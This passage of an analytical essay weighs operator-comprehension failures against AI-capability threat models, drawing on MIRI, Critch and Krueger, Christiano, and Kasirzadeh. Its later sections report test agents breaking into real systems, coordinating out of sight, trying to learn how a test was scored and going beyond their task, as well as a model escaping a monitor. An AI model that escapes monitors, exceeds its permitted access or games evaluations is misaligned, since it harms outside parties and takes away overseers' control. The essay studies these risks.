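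These gaps bias the figures in both directions. Short, easily solved outages often go unreported, which makes the typical failure look worse than it is. But silent failures also go unreported because nobody has noticed them, and these may be the failures operators understand least.

Hindsight makes it hard to decide which failures operators did not understand. Nearly every accident could count, since operators who had foreseen it would usually have prevented it. But once an investigator has explained the fault, it can look so obvious that the operators seem merely careless. Having two people classify each case does not solve this, because both read an account written by someone who already knew the cause.

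### Data that would settle the question

A better study would begin before anything went wrong. Researchers would choose a random sample of pipelines and record all their runs or a random selection, including successful ones. They would ask operators to predict what the system would do in specific situations, and plant harmless faults to see how long the operators took to find them. These tests would give each team a score for understanding that did not depend on whether it later had an accident.

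For each real failure, the researchers would record when the operators detected it, diagnosed it and acted, and how they first explained it. People who did not know the outcome could then judge how well the operators had understood the situation. Losses would need common measures, such as money, injuries and hours of lost service, because the outage studies mostly measured downtime.

Teams that understand their systems well may also have better managers and more money, which could also reduce losses. To separate these effects, a company with many similar pipelines could randomly assign some teams extra training and others hard limits on what their systems can do. If training reduced losses, that would be good evidence that poor understanding had been causing them. If only the limits helped, operators could perhaps stay safe without understanding their systems much better.

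Such a study could measure common failures within a few years, but not catastrophes. If researchers watched 10,000 pipelines for a year and saw no catastrophe, they could be 95 percent confident that the annual risk for each pipeline was below about 3 in 10,000. Among a million similar pipelines, a risk just below that limit could still mean almost 300 catastrophes a year. Engineers would have to estimate the worst case by examining what each pipeline can spend, delete or physically control, and by testing on a copy how far a failure could spread before anyone stopped it.

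## Comparison with threat models based on AI capability

Records of past failures are useful only if future failures resemble them. Some researchers think failures involving sufficiently capable AI would be different, because people could no longer correct their mistakes. If they are right, the failures that operators have caught and repaired are a poor guide to the largest danger.

### Why greater ability might remove second chances

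*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out this argument in full. MIRI wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities.

The capability-based argument starts from customer demand for AI that can complete long and difficult tasks. To do that, a system has to keep working towards a goal and find ways past obstacles, including people who try to switch it off or change its goal. It would not need to fear death or hate anyone to resist them. This resistance is only a nuisance while the system is less able than its operators, but once it plans better than they do, every attempt to correct it may fail.

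Developers would therefore have to give the system the right goal before that point, and MIRI doubts that they can. They train AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and often can't explain why a model makes a particular choice. Testing might not help, because a system could behave well until it had a real chance to take control. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Engineers usually learn from failures, but MIRI's *AGI Ruin* warns that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments act aggressively.

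The timing formula from accident theory helps explain why an adversary is different. A capable adversary could lengthen the time people take to detect, diagnose and stop a fault by hiding its actions, giving false explanations and blocking repairs. It might also be very fast. MIRI imagines, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about 192 years of thinking in a week, though MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down.

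A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* argues that a takeover would seem about a third as likely if developers first had three years to work with AI near human level. This is one person's judgement, but those years would let developers make serious mistakes while they could still stop the systems. A third of MIRI's figure would still be a 30 percent chance of extinction.

AI companies' safety frameworks adopt a milder version of the argument by calling for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic has associated one such level, ASL-4, with AI "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down", as quoted by MIRI. Such thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on whether its users know what they have connected it to. The booksellers' programs would have fallen far below any of them.

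This argument still depends largely on a lack of understanding. Developers would build a system with the wrong goal because they could not see what their training had produced. The system's ability would then keep them from fixing it.

### Power without superintelligence

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, is also about extinction but does not start from superintelligence. They call AI "prepotent" if it would change the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to try. They list several abilities that might each be enough to make an AI prepotent, including outperforming the world's best scientists and engineers, persuading nations to hand over control, and copying itself and using up resources faster than people can respond. The last of these needs no general intelligence,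 just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal because it only has to overwhelm the animal's immune system.

Critch and Krueger say that people need three abilities to delegate work to AI successfully. They must be able to understand how a system works and what it will do (comprehension), tell it what to do (instruction), and keep or regain charge of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed (control). Someone can control a machine by unplugging it without understanding how it works. A comprehension gap is therefore most dangerous where control is also weak, as with the internet, which has no owner who could shut it down.

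Critch and Krueger do not assume superhuman intelligence, but they do assume extraordinary power, since their "prepotent AI" is unstoppable by definition. They also expect any powerful AI system to spread, because its makers can sell copies and rivals will imitate it. If so, research on how one person can safely use one machine would miss much of the danger. Their example is the Flash Crash, in which competing firms' programs interacted. This focus on interacting systems is close to the comprehension-centred model, but that model does not require the AI to be unstoppable.

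In 1960, Norbert Wiener imagined an automated bottle factory that bankrupted its owner by making far more bottles than anyone would buy. CNBC's story about the surplus drinks cans is very similar. Wiener was particularly worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in before it is complete. A machine can act this quickly and irrevocably without being intelligent.

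### Losing control gradually

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, combines the two threat models in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half, AI becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure. If the police use it to reduce reported crime, for instance, it may find ways to stop people from reporting crimes. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to fix. In the second half, training has produced some systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as that helps them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail, and their failures cause others to fail.

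The failure in Christiano's story could look like one of Perrow's accidents while it was happening. People clear up and rebuild after an ordinary accident, but after this one the influence-seeking systems would still be running, and people probably could not get rid of them.

He also warns that people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one before a catastrophic one. A long record of successful repairs is therefore not very reassuring, but it isn't evidence of danger either, because it would look the same if automation were safe.

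Carl Shulman, who commented on the post, doubted that the intermediate period in this story would last. He thought people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to undo the damage or, if they had lost the power to do so, soon lose almost all control. Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano had said that the period might last only about a year and that his median expectation was for people to avoid catastrophe.

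In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take work back from 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying. The first problem is dependence, which ordinary software can also create, so only the second requires a capable opponent.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which superintelligence causes suddenly, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. The paper's example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

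Whether harm accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage every year and society collapses if the total passes 50. If people repair half of the existing damage each year, the total never goes above 20. If they repair only a tenth, the total passes 50 in the seventh year, even though AI still does only 10 units of damage a year.

The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs a reason to expect that people will repair damage too slowly. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived every past collapse of a civilisation, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected. COVID-19, one of the paper's examples, is good evidence that a local crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, and the same connections helped countries share vaccines and research. Much of the 2040 scenario also involves deliberate misuse, such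 as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, so it is only partly about operators who don't understand their systems.

### Incompetence and ordinary technology

Kendiukhov's 2026 paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, objects that most stories about AI takeover assume fairly competent people and therefore need a brilliant AI to defeat them. Kendiukhov asks what a moderately capable AI could do if governments and companies responded badly. For example, a company might leave out a safety technique because it adds 2 percent to costs, or a ministry might order a laboratory to turn off its safeguards.

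One of Kendiukhov's real examples comes from OpenAI, where a programming error reversed a training signal, so the training rewarded sexually explicit text that it should have penalised. The team was asleep during the training and noticed only after it had finished.

In many of Kendiukhov's scenarios, people know about the danger and carry on, so better understanding would not be enough. The AIs are also slightly better than people in the fields that matter, so the argument does not show what weaker systems could do. One commenter adds that such disasters might limit themselves, because if buggy AI-written software and scams made the internet almost unusable, they could also disrupt the chip factories and research laboratories that AI development depends on.

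Bad management can also release a danger that already exists. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a poorly maintained Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A mundane lapse was deadly because the laboratory worked with anthrax. An AI company could lose control of a dangerous model through an equally mundane leak. Careless management would make such a leak more likely, and a more capable model could do more harm once leaked.

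Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, with people staying in control. A growing share of people's jobs would consist of controlling AI. They reject drastic measures against superintelligence because they think such measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience. That answer fits the comprehension-centred model's focus on how people use technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to adapt.

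That may already be too optimistic for the most advanced systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing them. The British regulators' 2026 survey of finance firms also found fast adoption of AI agents. These findings don't refute a forecast about decades, but they suggest that oversight may lag in the meantime.

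### How the two models differ

| | Capability-centred | Comprehension-centred |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | A capable system causes harm, in pursuit of its own aims or a misuser's | Systems combine in ways that operators cannot predict, see or stop in time |
| **Warning signs** | Perhaps few, because a system could behave well until it was strong enough | Many small failures, if people notice and report them |
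| **Speed** | Possibly sudden, once ability passes some level | From seconds in a market to years in a silent failure |
| **Likely ceiling of harm** | Extinction | Depends on what the pipeline controls; often one firm or service, but much higher for weapons |
| **Chance of recovery** | Poor if the system resists | Usually good, unless the harm is irreversible or people depend too heavily on the system |
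| **Main policy** | Limits on what developers may build | Limits on what people may connect, and on how fast it may act |

MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. It also wants governments to build an "off switch", which would involve tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites. The ban would not have affected Knight Capital's order router or the 737 MAX. A working spending limit would have prevented almost all of Knight's losses, but it would do little about a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

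Some simple safeguards work only because the system does not react to them. Staged release, for example, protects people from faults they do not understand, but a capable system with a hidden aim could behave properly on the first 1 percent of machines and pursue that aim only after wider release.

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development, plus a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data. MIRI's off switch would also help somewhat against interaction failures. One of MIRI's examples of a "limited" mishap is a widespread internet slowdown caused by AIs stuck in looping interactions, nearly the same problem as the booksellers' but on a much larger scale.

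### Objections to the comprehension-centred model

People have recovered from most of the losses described so far, so the harm from failures of understanding may be self-limiting. Stock markets rebounded quickly, and airlines resumed flying after each outage. But much of this recovery depended on safeguards such as trading halts, which many other industries lack, and the 737 MAX was repaired only after 346 people had died.

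A short record is also weak evidence about rare, very large losses. Suppose one failure in a thousand costs more than $1 billion. A record of 100 failures would then have a 90 percent chance of including no loss that large, but 10,000 failures would almost certainly include at least one. Real losses may be less extreme, and hard limits can prevent the largest ones. The record supports the view that most failures stay small, but it doesn't establish that they all will.

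People also safely use many things they do not understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how they work. But anaesthetists' comprehension gap is small, because they can predict what a dose is likely to do, monitor the patient's breathing, and respond when something goes wrong. Their experience also stays useful because the drug does not change. A supplier can change an AI model overnight, so experience with the old version may no longer apply.

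This objection narrows the claim, because operators don't need to know how every part works if they can reliably predict a system's behaviour and safely stop it. The dangerous systems are those that change often, act quickly or can't be stopped safely.

People also understood some disasters in advance and allowed them to happen. Lawyers had warned that Robodebt's method was unlawful, and an engineer had proposed a warning about the mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island. A useful test is whether telling the people at the controls one accurate sentence would have prevented the harm. It probably would have at Dhahran, where the Patriot's computer only needed a restart, and the Lion Air crew might have survived if someone had told them about MCAS and the two switches. Robodebt's leaders, however, continued despite the lawyers' warning.

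This objection is largely right about Robodebt and similar cases, but it also applies to capable AI. Critch and Krueger's list of possible routes to extinction includes the voluntary deployment of a technology that people know is dangerous.

The hardest objection to answer is that an accident does not adapt to attempts to fix it. If one repair fails, engineers can try another, whereas a capable adversary could learn from each attempt and block the next. But recovery can fail even without an adversary if the harm is irreversible. For example, a very simple program could send a false warning of a missile attack, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile launched in response.

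Dependence can also make recovery too slow. If hospitals have enough generator fuel for three days and engineers need five to restore the power grid, patients could die even though nothing is resisting the repair.

These replies are better at explaining how a catastrophe could happen than how humanity could die out. In the nuclear example, most of the destructive power comes from the weapons, and governments can keep launch decisions out of automated pipelines. In the power cut, the harm would have to spread very widely and last a long time to threaten civilisation. None of the accidents covered so far came close to that.

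### AI agents that left their tests

In several incidents in 2026, capable AI agents did real damage during tests that their operators had misunderstood. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main goal appeared to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

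Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

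In August, AISI reported a similar incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people.

| Tester | What operators seem not to have known | What the agents' ability contributed |
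|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | That agents they believed to be isolated were communicating | Breaking into another organisation's systems and working together |
| Anthropic | That the test was connected to the real internet | Entering real systems |
| AISI | That some agents had gone beyond their task while the test was running | Acting against real targets with access that AISI had given them |

The entry for AISI is partly an inference, because the institute added real-time monitoring only after the incident.

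Both the models' ability and the operators' ignorance mattered. Much weaker agents could not have broken into real systems, even with an accidental internet connection. In Anthropic's cases, the same models would have attacked only simulated targets if the test had been closed off as intended. The two factors are harder to separate in the OpenAI case, because isolation that works against weak agents may fail against stronger ones. Operators who understood a test can therefore stop understanding it just by switching to a stronger model.

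Suppose one test in 100 has an unnoticed connection, and agents misuse such a connection one time in 50. One test in 5,000 then leads to an incident, and halving either rate halves the number of incidents. Dividing the blame into percentages therefore makes little sense, and it is more practical to ask which rate people can reduce faster.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. None of these changes required less capable agents, and by 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing. Greater capability might even have helped in Anthropic's cases, but only if the models had used it to recognise that the systems were real and had then stopped.

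### When monitoring gets harder

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors look for mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, so defences against both threats depend on monitoring. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning.

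Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports some of the results. Without writing down its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has much less to examine if the model can solve problems this way.

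Researchers also asked models to escape a simulated test environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected environments, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of all runs. If all the remaining runs count as attempts, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because the model was asked to escape, the test did not measure how often it would try in normal use.

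Better behaviour may not make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose new training halves how often agents attempt something forbidden, but the share of attempts that nobody notices rises from 15 to 45 percent. The number of unnoticed attempts then increases by half.

Ordinary errors can also hide deliberate ones. Suppose a company's agents cause 1,000 unexplained errors a year and its staff have time to investigate 50. If one error is deliberate and looks like the rest, the staff have a 5 percent chance of investigating it. If the company reduces the total to 100, the chance rises to 50 percent. Someone who worries only about capable AI therefore has good reason to care about ordinary errors.

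Christiano argues that people can suppress influence-seeking systems only if they have "some kind of epistemic advantage" over them, which means knowing or noticing something the systems cannot work around. A comprehension gap makes that advantage harder to keep. People will have to automate the monitoring if AI becomes more sophisticated than they are, and Christiano warns that the automated monitors might then seek influence too.

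Dependence could also delay a shutdown after people recognise the danger. MIRI expects shutting AI down to become more expensive as the economy relies more heavily on it. If a hospital or bank cannot work without a system, its managers may keep that system running while they argue about whether a warning is real.

The two threat models lead to conflicting conclusions about whether to use more capable AI to help operators understand their automation. An agent that can diagnose an outage in minutes would help operators who cannot, but it would also be another powerful system with access to everything it inspected. Even very high ability does not guarantee reliability. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person, but researchers found a flaw that amateurs could learn to exploit to beat it consistently.
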